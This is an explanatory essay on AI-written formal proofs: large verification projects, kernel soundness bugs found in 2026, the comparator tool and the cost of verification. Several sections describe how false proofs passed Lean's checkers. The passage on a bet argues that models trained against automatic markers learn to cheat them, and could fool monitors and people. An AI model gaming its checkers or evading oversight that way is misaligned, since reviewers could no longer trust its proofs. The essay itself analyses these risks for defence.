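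The Lean scores are now out of date. Since then, AI systems have written the Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes the progress agents had already made by March 2026 in verifying the algorithms in a standard university textbook, using the language F* and its extension Pulse. The researchers had given up on an earlier attempt because their models weren't good enough, even after training on more than a million lines of code and proofs.

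*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that agents verified about 50 textbook algorithms in F*. It also describes how an AI agent completed a 7,800-line Rocq proof about one stage of a compiler in about 96 hours. This was easier than starting from nothing because the agent could adapt an expert's proof for a similar stage. For comparison, Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark for Rocq, took about 60,000 lines.

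Progress in mathematics may still overstate progress on software. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several startups, including &Truth and Axiom, are building AI systems to verify software with Lean. But training a model for this is harder than training one for mathematics, partly because software is messier.

### When the model writes the contract too

Yu and Martins tested whether a model could write the contract, the code and the proof on 73 programming tasks. The model received a description in English and some examples, and wrote a contract in Why3, another verification tool that uses automatic solvers. The contract had to agree with the examples and was then frozen, so the model could repair its code or its proof but couldn't make the contract easier to meet.

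For each task, the model wrote four versions of the program, combining two ways of storing the data with two ways of repeating a step. At least one version passed the verifier for 49 of the 73 tasks, or 67%. The most successful kind of program passed for 44, so the other three added five tasks. If a program fails verification, it may help to ask for one with a different structure.

The 67% isn't comparable with the AlgoVeri scores, because the tasks differ and a model that writes its own contract can misunderstand the task. Checking against a few examples catches only some of those misunderstandings.

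For some jobs, a tool can derive the contract, so neither a person nor a model has to write it. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system for translating programs from Rocq to Lean. The system uses the original program to generate a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, then checks the AI's translation and proof against it. This works well for translation because the job is to reproduce the old program's behavior, including its mistakes.

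### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a software-verification company, took their specifications from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually tests open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. For each library, programmers have written one or more small programs, called entry points, that pass these inputs to the library. A typical entry point might pass an input to an image decoder and check whether the decoder crashes.

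Claude turned each fuzz test into a claim about every input up to a certain size, then tried to prove it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

For each entry point, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Because the proof covers assertions, it can establish more than memory safety. If a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the proof shows that the assertion holds for every input in range. But a decoder that turned every photograph black would still satisfy the specification if the test only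 looked for crashes.

The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), or about 750,000 lines per entry point on average. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* gives about 600,000 lines for a typical proof. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, but a reviewer still has to read the specifications and the description of the computer on which the proofs rely.

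Claude worked on the compiled program, which consists of instructions for the processor. A compiler bug like the one in Vyper therefore couldn't make the program differ from the one in the proof. But the proofs make several other assumptions:

| Condition | What the proof doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| The input is under 64 MB | Larger files |
| The program starts at one of the chosen entry points | Library functions that the test never uses |
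| It runs as a single thread, one step after another | Faults that arise when two parts run at the same time |
| It is a self-contained program for RISC-V processors | The versions compiled for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers |
| Linux behaves as the researchers' model describes | Any difference between the model and the real system |
| It has a fixed amount of memory | Behaviour with a different amount |

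The RISC-V condition matters a lot in practice because the same source code can behave differently when compiled for another processor, particularly if the code breaks one of C's rules. The proofs are still good evidence about the source code, but they don't guarantee how it will behave on an ordinary laptop.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project aimed at this gap. The two companies used AI models with expert guidance to produce a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, including its standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V's, which makes the processor harder to describe. The result shows that such a proof is possible, but it covers only one program, which is far less than 123 libraries.

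### The bugs that the proofs exposed

While trying to prove the libraries safe, Claude found faults that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine lists several:

- In one decompression routine, a counter could drop below its minimum and wrap round to a huge value, so the program could write outside its memory.
- An image decoder failed only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs, because they can run many more of them.
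- One program could read outside its data if it opened and closed files in a particular order.
- libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let a program get round a restriction on which files it could load.

RBC-Ukraine puts the total in the hundreds, but it relied on another outlet's report, so the number is less certain than the examples. The examples show why proof can find bugs that fuzzing misses. A fuzzer finds a bug only if it happens to try an input that triggers it. Someone trying to prove that the counter never wraps around has to show that it is always above zero when the program subtracts from it, and they find the bug when they reach a case where they can't show this.

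Claude also repaired the faults and proved the repaired programs. Those proofs don't protect people still using the old versions, so users benefit only if each project accepts the fix. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude couldn't prove. The 239 are therefore the successes from a larger set, not a measure of the success rate.

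The results are impressive even with these limits, because Anthropic says this kind of verification used to take experts years, and the libraries were real software that nobody had designed to be easy to verify. But the work relied on specifications that were already implicit in the tests, and "doesn't crash" means much the same thing for every library. The shop couldn't get its approval rule this way unless one of its tests already contained it.

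### What a failed proof means

A failed proof may reveal a bug, but it may also mean that the prover needs more help. Two small changes to `HasApproval` show the difference.

First, suppose the programmer replaces the `if` line with `found := Matches(approvals[i], id);`. In the earlier example, the program sets `found` to true at refund 40, then sets it back to false at refund 31. The solver can't show that each repetition preserves the invariant, because the repetition for refund 31 breaks it. The shop would refuse a refund that a manager had approved, so this is a real bug.

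Now suppose the programmer keeps the correct code but deletes the second invariant. The program behaves as before, but the proof fails. The verifier can still prove that `i` equals the length of the list after the loop, but it can't prove anything about `found`. It might report a counterexample in which the list is empty and `found` is true, even though the program correctly returns false when run on an empty list.

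Yu and Martins provide some evidence of how common the second situation is. Their model wrote 292 programs, of which 96 passed the verifier at first and 154 after two rounds of repair. In those rounds, the model could add invariants and other hints but couldn't change what the programs did. So at least 58 of the 196 programs that failed at first already met their contracts. The other 138 may have had bugs or just needed better hints.

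A reviewer can usually narrow down the cause:

| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | It gives a wrong result on the counterexample | Fix the code |
| The contract is wrong | The result breaks the contract but is what the manager wants | Take the case back to the manager |
| A hint is missing or too weak | The real program can't reach the state in the counterexample | Strengthen the invariant |
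| The solver gave up | It ran out of time and found no counterexample | Break the proof into smaller steps or simplify the code |

Updates to the tools can also cause failures, as with Ochem's memory-copying code. In Lean and Rocq, a failed attempt often gives the reviewer less information, because the author may not have found the right steps. One useful response is to have the AI try to prove that some input makes the program break its contract. If the kernel accepts that proof, the program and the contract definitely do not match.

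Some teams attempt proofs mainly to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including some caused by the timing of different parts of the program. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but warn that it doesn't prove the remaining code correct.

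Don Syme, who designed the programming language F#, created Lean Squad to make such work routine. In this workflow for GitHub projects, AI agents repeatedly return to the code, choose parts that seem worth verifying, write down what those parts should do, and attempt proofs in Lean. Most of these projects aren't written in Lean, so the agents often prove facts about a model of the code. A bug they find this way is real if it also appears when somebody runs the actual program. To know whether a successful proof applies to the code, somebody has to compare the model with the code as described earlier.

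The shop needs a policy for proofs that stay unfinished. It could give the agent a fixed number of attempts, with the contract frozen, and require it to list every condition it couldn't prove. If the only unproven condition is that a search won't run slowly on a very long list, a reviewer can read and test the search loop. If the agent can't prove the approval rule, the shop should keep the code out of use until somebody finds out why.

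## Checking what the proof takes for granted

After the checker accepts the AI's refund proof, the shop still relies on things nobody has proved correct, such as the checker itself, the compiler and the bank's software. These make up the trusted base. A fault in any of them can invalidate the guarantee, so the reviewer needs a list of them and a way to check each one.

### What belongs on the list

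| Part | How it can fail | How to audit it |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms and skipped proofs | Somebody assumed the very thing that needed proving | Have a tool list every assumption behind the theorem, and reject any that isn't on an approved list |
| Checker | A bug makes it accept a false proof | Recheck the proof with an independent checker, and keep both up to date |
| Compiler | The program that runs differs from the one in the proof | Use a verified compiler, or prove the compiled program |
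| Runtime and libraries | The code that manages memory or large numbers goes wrong | Fuzz them, and install fixes quickly |
| Operating system and hardware | The machine doesn't behave as the proof assumes | Repeat the check on a different kind of machine |
| Unverified code beside the verified part | It passes on bad data or mishandles a result | Mark the boundary, then review and fuzz everything outside it |

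An axiom is a statement that the author declares true without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, which mathematicians routinely rely on. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those in imported files. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the team needs this list as well as the check marks in Lean's editor, because the marks still appear if the theorem depends on another one whose author wrote `sorry`. In that case, the list includes an axiom called `sorryAx`. The shop can make its build fail whenever the list contains anything beyond the three standard axioms. Dafny's `audit` command reports assumptions in a similar way.

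A proof can't eliminate every assumption. The refund contract relies on the bank paying what the ledger records, and the shop can't prove that about another company's software. The shop can write the assumption down, check it against the bank's statements every day, and name somebody to deal with any mismatch.

Dafny, Verus and similar tools also depend on a solver, a large program with its own bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver. The bug could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier, and fixed it.

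The compiler belongs on the list even when the source code is correct, as Vyper's broken locks showed. Teams can sometimes choose which tool to trust for translating their code. SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to statistics to protect privacy, doesn't go through Lean's compiler. According to slides by Lean's developers, a custom tool produces the code that Amazon runs, so SampCert's users have to trust that tool instead.

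Hardware is the hardest part to audit, and few teams can inspect a chip. Intel's 1994 Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly, and no proof about a program would have revealed the fault. However, a fault in one chip design is unlikely to affect a different design in the same way.

### lean-zip: how an AI wrote and proved it

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude build it with little human guidance. As de Moura describes it, the work had four steps:

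1. Claude wrote a readable Lean program for the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The program passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved theorems about the program's key properties.
4. Claude began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the first. This was unfinished in February 2026.

With the names shortened, the main theorem is:

```
decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
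```

If you compress any data at any level and then decompress the result, you get the original back without an error. The first version of the theorem applied only to data under 1 GB. De Moura attributes this limit to how Claude built the proof, which gave the program a fixed budget of steps. In the version that Lean's developers presented in June 2026, the caller chooses the maximum output size, and the theorem covers any data that fits within it.

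The theorem is useful, but it proves less than it seems to. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The zlib tests help rule this out. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, so it doesn't cover a malicious file that an attacker made with another program.

### What 105 million fuzzing runs found

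*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with such files. The author first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, then gave the code to a Claude agent. Without the theorems, the agent couldn't tell that the code was verified, which might have led it to give up early.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They completed 105,823,818 runs across six parts of the program, including those that decompress data and those that unpack ZIP and tar archives. The agent also made 48 test files by hand, modelled on past vulnerabilities in zlib, and used tools that detect memory errors as a program runs.

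It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two faults outside the proofs:

- **Lean's runtime.** This is the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. When a program requested an enormous array, the runtime's calculation of the size wrapped round to a small number. It then reserved too little memory, and the incoming data could overflow it. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this fault.
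- **lean-zip's archive parser.** This part reads the headers of ZIP files, and Claude had proved nothing about it. It took the size stated in the header and requested that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A file of 156 bytes could therefore crash the program, which is a denial of service. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

The parser used a stated length without checking it, a mistake similar to Heartbleed. This mistake also meant that a ZIP file could trigger the fault in the runtime. One check in the parser would have protected lean-zip from both problems, but other Lean programs would still have needed the runtime fix.

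The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but I would credit much of it to the language rather than the theorem. Lean normally checks that array accesses are in range, so an unverified Lean program might have done equally well. The fuzzers were mainly looking for crashes and memory errors, which the round-trip theorem doesn't cover. The essay reports no matching attack on the C version of zlib, so we don't know how many faults the same effort would have found there.

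### Older evidence from compilers and distributed systems

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah tested it alongside ordinary compilers, using random C programs generated by their tool, Csmith. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs, since any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

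"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to compiler developers. The tests found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster and which the proof covered. Every other compiler tested had bugs in those stages. The bugs found in CompCert were in parts outside the proof, such as the front end that reads the source code. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the tests could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code.

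This is strong evidence for verification because the same tool had found the same kind of bug in all the other compilers, but there is no such comparison for lean-zip.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy of the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
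|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

In all three cases, most of the faults were where verified code met something else. A team that verifies its refund function should spend the reviewing time it saves on the website form that feeds the function and the code that sends its payments to the bank.

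### The kernel faults of July and August 2026

Fuzzing lean-zip exposed no fault in Lean's kernel, but in July 2026 Lean's developers had to repair the kernel twice within a week, both times for a soundness bug. These bugs meant the kernel could accept a proof of a false statement, and from there a proof of anything.

Both also involved metaprograms, which are programs inside a Lean file that run while Lean processes it. Authors use them to add notation and proof commands, but metaprograms can also send definitions straight to the kernel, skipping checks that Lean would otherwise make first.

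Patrick Hulin found the first fault with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious metaprogram could exploit it only while running in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to cheat, so the fault added little risk. The fault did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

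The second fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz proposed that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it was false.

The developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traced the error to how the kernel handled certain data types nested inside others. The kernel builds a simplified helper type for these, and in doing so it discarded some of the information the author had supplied without checking it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's work to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix within an hour and released it the same day. The fault was in the kernel's code, and Lean's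 underlying logic was sound.

### Why a second checker accepted the false proof

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, which did check the part that the official kernel skipped. However, Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated fault, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's developer had since fixed. That version missed exactly the kind of error that the skipped part contained.

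Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggests both faults were discovered at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

Anyone who ran the latest nanoda would have caught the false proof, so Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises updating both checkers. The episode also shows that adding checkers gives limited protection. An honest mistake would rarely trigger two unrelated faults at once, but a writer trying to get a false proof accepted can deliberately trigger both in one proof, and can use public bug reports to find such faults.

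More faults followed in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three routes to a false proof, all found with the company's internal models. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records how other checkers fared:

| Fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer to a question could depend on what it had answered before | nanoda rejected both of the false proofs based on it |
| The kernel failed to reject a malformed expression when deciding whether it was a logical statement | nanoda accepted the false proof as well, but the developers believe that another checker, lean4lean, doesn't have the fault |
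| A counter in Lean's runtime could wrap round and corrupt memory on a machine with at least 18 GB free | nanoda was unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

nanoda therefore helped in two cases out of three. In the other, two separately written programs had the same weakness, much as the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. lean4lean has the opposite record on one point, since it shared the nested-type fault from July. Its developers had copied that part from the official kernel.

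The same update raised the minimum version of GMP, the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Earlier versions have bugs that can make Lean give wrong results in rare cases. Someone who audited only the few thousand lines of the kernel would have missed these bugs.

According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three August faults can only be triggered by deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. That is reassuring for most existing mathematics, but less so for a team that gets its proofs from an AI agent. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

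### When the compiled code disagrees with the logic

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Its write-up, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The proof used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it, because this can be much faster than working through the logical definition.

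The two methods disagreed about one function, which extracts part of a string of text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could then prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's theorem.

Lean's editor showed check marks beside the proof. But `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom in addition to the three standard ones, showing that the proof relied on compiled code. A build that allowed only the standard axioms would have rejected it. Trail of Bits found the problem while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement itself within five days.

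The disagreement can affect verified software without showing up in the axiom list. Suppose somebody proves a theorem about a program that cuts up strings, using only the logical definition. The list would contain nothing unusual, because the proof never ran compiled code. But the shop's server would run compiled code, and for extreme inputs it could do something that the theorem rules out. This particular mismatch is unlikely in ordinary use, but a team should still run its usual tests on the compiled program after proving the source correct.

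### Checking the statement separately

A malicious proof file can attack the kernel, but it could also use a metaprogram to change what the notation in a theorem means, so that Lean proves a different statement from the one the reviewer reads. The metaprogram could also alter files on the reviewer's computer. The guide to validating proofs classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends comparator for anything in that class.

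Lean's developers launched comparator in June 2026, according to Lean. They originally built it for competitions in which AI models prove theorems. The reviewer writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The AI submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool then does the following:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the file's code can touch.
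2. It exports the results as plain data, so that nothing from the solution can run during the later steps.
3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It passes the exported proof to the kernel, and to other kernels if the reviewer asks for them.

The challenge file protects the reviewer only if it is correct and nobody has tampered with it. Building the solution could let its code change the challenge file, so the reviewer must not have built the solution on the same machine before running Comparator. Comparator also relies on the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. Its documentation includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox.

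Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the AI has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose the challenge asks whether a conjecture is true and leaves the answer for the AI to fill in. The AI could define its answer as the conjecture itself, then prove that the two are equivalent. Comparator would accept this, even though it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. According to its documentation, a separate checker, possibly a person, must always review such solutions.

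AI-written software is nearly always a case of this kind, because the program is a definition that the AI fills in. For the refund function, comparator can confirm that the AI proved the manager's contract and didn't alter it. The reviewer still has to judge whether every program that meets the contract would be acceptable to the shop.

### Independent kernels and verified checkers

After the July faults, Lean's developers said they would invest in more checkers. Lean now comes with five, and a strict setting makes comparator use several of them. The extra checks take a modest amount of processor time. In Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of checkers, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest entry takes about one.

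In late November 2026 the arena had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, and 97 invalid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The other 27 accepted none, though several declined or failed to finish some of the tests. The invalid proofs are public, so authors can correct their checkers until they pass. A perfect score is therefore little evidence that a checker would reject kinds of invalid proof that nobody has found yet.

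Another approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself, so that theorems about it can be proved in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and ran 20–50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, but the proof does not yet cover nested data types, which were involved in the false Collatz proof. Lean4lean could therefore contain the same fault without contradicting any theorem proved about it.

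The guide describes two of the five checkers that come with Lean, con-leche and con-ron, as verified. In the arena, each rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined the other three. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a verified checker for a different logic. Candle's proof extends to the machine code that runs.

A verified checker still relies on assumptions that its proof doesn't cover. A checker written in Lean runs on Lean's runtime, so a runtime bug like August's counter fault could undermine it. It also can't establish that Lean's logic is free of contradictions, because Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. But these assumptions are fewer and better studied than those required to trust a large C++ program.

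The shop doesn't need to run every check on every change. It could list the axioms on each build, which takes seconds, and run comparator with at least two up-to-date kernels before it releases code that moves money. If the kernels disagree, it should hold the release until somebody knows why.

### A bet on whether a false proof will survive scrutiny

Two people who work on formal verification have bet 256 dollars on how well these defences will hold. The one who expects them to fail wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

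- It passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it.
- It turns out to be wrong, through either a subtly incorrect statement or a fault in Lean.
- Finding the flaw takes at least 48 hours.

The bettor who expects this to happen works in security and has about eight years' experience with formal methods. The bettor argues that companies want to train models on tasks a machine can mark, and that Lean proofs are about the best such tasks. But models trained against an automatic marker tend to learn to cheat it, as the SpecBench agents' lookup table illustrated. A model that learned to get past both the kernel and the systems monitoring the model could probably deceive people too. The bettor also points to attacks that exploit the physics of memory chips, which no list of assumptions had included.

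The other bettor, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, agrees that more soundness bugs will turn up and that some model will exploit one, but doubts that the result would fool experts for two days. The bettor argues that such tricks tend to be fragile and that Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Tampering also requires a few distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Comparator's exported file can't run code, so experts can examine it safely for as long as they like.

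The sceptical bettor worries mainly about size, because a small trick could be hard to find in 100 million lines. Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries already total more than that.

The Collatz case gives some support to both. A false proof got past the official kernel and an independent one, but people who examined it could tell it was a cheat. I think the bet is more likely to be lost through a misleading statement than through a kernel fault. More kernel faults will probably turn up, but an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped most of the false proofs from July and August. No kernel can detect a wrong definition, and experts missed 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest.

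The defenders also have an easier task in the bet than they would in ordinary software work, because a claimed solution to a famous problem attracts experts within hours. Nobody outside the shop will ever look at the proof of its refund function, so a flaw there could last far longer than two days.

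## Measuring the cost and deciding where to pay it

Rechecking a finished proof takes little effort. Most of the work is in writing the contract, getting code to meet it, and handling later changes to that code. A team that counts only the first proof will underestimate the work a reviewability rule requires.

| Cost | Refund example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tasks | The model can't finish currency conversion in a form that the verifier accepts | Give the same model the same tasks with and without the rule |
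| Human and computing time | Engineers correct the contract while an agent works on the proof | Record hours and AI bills for each change |
| Slower programs | The provable search through approvals takes longer | Time both versions on realistic data |
| Upkeep | A change to gift cards breaks old proofs | Record the hours spent on repairs |
| Software nobody can specify | The refund page has to be easy to use | List the requirements that have no contract |

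### Tasks the model no longer completes

Vempaty and colleagues, who counted missing postconditions, also compared test results for programs with and without a postcondition. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the programs, and Dafny's verifier had accepted them.

| Share passing hidden tests | With a postcondition | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.2% of 86 | 94.2% of 1,539 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 59.6% of 213 | 66.1% of 1,995 |
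| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.2% of 1,032 | 62.6% of 8,416 |

Vempaty and colleagues say that the gaps of 6.5 to 14 percentage points don't show that contracts cause failures. The model chose when to write a contract, and it did so about twice as often on LiveCodeBench as on the easier HumanEval. If it also wrote them more often for the harder tasks within each collection, those programs would have failed more tests even without contracts. The HumanEval figure is especially weak evidence because the model attempted each task ten times, so the 86 programs could come from as few as nine tasks.

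They also compared VCG, their system for producing verified code, with a plain request to the same model for Rust code. The pass rates differed by 3–5 points, apparently to VCG's disadvantage. VCG uses seven agents to plan, specify, write and prove a program before converting it to Rust, so the gap can't be attributed to verification alone.

Accepting only fully verified code could lower the success rate by far more than 5 points. VCG fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one Rust benchmark (52%) and 1,545 of 6,870 on a harder one (22%), and this rule would have rejected the rest. The real loss is smaller than the share of rejected attempts, because some of them would have failed even if no proof were required, and a task is lost only if all ten attempts fail. To measure the loss, a team would have to compare results with and without the proof requirement, using the same tasks, information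 and number of attempts, and count every failure, including programs that never compiled.

### Less common and restricted languages

Models learn a language mainly from existing code, so a rule that requires an obscure language can make them less capable. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models. On Python and Java, they solved an average of 79% of tasks at the first attempt. They did worse overall on R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket, though in several cases the results were comparable. They did far worse on Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no public code to learn from.

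The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and none of the languages was a safe subset. Still, the results suggest that models would have less trouble with a restricted version of a popular language than with a new one. Code that obeys MISRA C is still C, so a model trained on C needs to learn only what to avoid.

Written instructions can make up for some of the missing training. Philipp gave the agents in the SPARK project a file of rules, worked examples and advice on failed proofs, which they updated after each project. They completed every module they attempted, although several were only prototypes. In *APAS-VERUS*, Milnes describes using agents to implement and verify a textbook of algorithms in Verus. Before every task, the agents read 29 documents of coding standards, nearly 7,000 lines in all. Milnes thinks writing these standards earlier would have sped up the project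 considerably.

Models can also be wrong about what a restricted language allows. Milnes's agents often said that Verus couldn't do something, and Milnes made them test the claim. Of 168 such experiments, 107 succeeded and 61 revealed real limits. A team that believed the agents without testing would have given up usable features.

### What a proof used to cost

The usual historical benchmark for proof effort is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or half a working day and 23 lines of proof per line of code. In CompCert, the verified C compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

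Part of seL4's price was the cost of going first. Its developers thought they could do it again in eight person-years, as astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, reports. The same essay argues that costs rise steeply with size. In the limited data available, effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, proof length grows with the square of the specification's length, and specifications grow in proportion to the code. If a project of L lines takes P person-years, one of n lines would therefore take about:

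```
P × (n / L)²
```

seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years to verify. If effort grows with the square of code size, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years even if seL4 had taken only eight.

The formula is based on very few projects, all from before AI agents. But if it is even roughly right, dividing a program into parts that can be proved separately saves a lot of effort. Proving ten separate components of 1,000 lines each would take a tenth of the effort of proving one program of 10,000 lines. The saving disappears if the components depend on each other's internal details, because the proofs then have to cover the combinations.

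### What AI has changed

In Philipp's project, three modules took about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros of AI use. One of them was an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had spent about six weeks doing comparable work by hand, and supervising the agents took six hours. That is a fortyfold saving in time, or about twentyfold after counting review and preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. The proof covered only run-time errors.

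Harder proofs have shown smaller savings. Lean's developers describe how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a smart-contract language. As in Rust, the borrow checker controls which parts of a program may use a piece of data. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, four to five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas, and reasoning about function calls alone took two days. *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and Ebner, 2026) likewise reports that a human expert occasionally had to supply a key invariant.

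Milnes's accounts allow a rough comparison with ordinary programming. An unverified version of the textbook's algorithms took 309 hours for 31,800 lines of running code, or about 10 hours per thousand lines. The verified version took 1,123 hours for 56,500 lines, or about 20 hours per thousand. Milnes already knew the algorithms by then, which would have reduced the verified version's time, but was learning Verus, which would have increased it. For these well-understood algorithms, proof roughly doubled the human time per line, whereas at seL4's rate it would have multiplied that time many times over.

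Milnes puts the verified version at about 245,000 dollars, valuing a senior programmer's time at 375,000 dollars a year. Nearly all of that went on people, and AI use made up roughly 2%. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) found the AI budget more of a constraint. Spiwack wrote specifications for a small SAT solver, which decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once, and left nearly all the code and proofs to an agent. Generating the proofs used roughly a hundred times as much AI as generating the code, and a weekly allowance usually ran out in under two days. The work went much faster than writing the program and proof by hand, but Spiwack would probably have finished sooner by writing only the program.

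Scale is less of an obstacle than it was. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes a garbage collector, which recovers memory that a program no longer needs, and an implementation of TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic. Agents wrote more than 100,000 lines for each. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries were much longer, though they established a simpler property. The essay's forecast that AI would speed up verification 3–10 times over the next few years already looks too low for routine proofs.

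### Slower programs

A verified program can be slow because its authors chose a method that was easy to prove correct. Code compiled with CompCert can run more slowly than code from other compilers because CompCert leaves out aggressive optimisations that nobody has verified. Spiwack's agent sometimes made an algorithm less efficient to help with a proof. When Milnes had an AI check the verified functions against the speeds stated in the textbook, it found 16 faults in the parallel algorithms. The proofs hadn't caught these faults because the contracts didn't cover speed.

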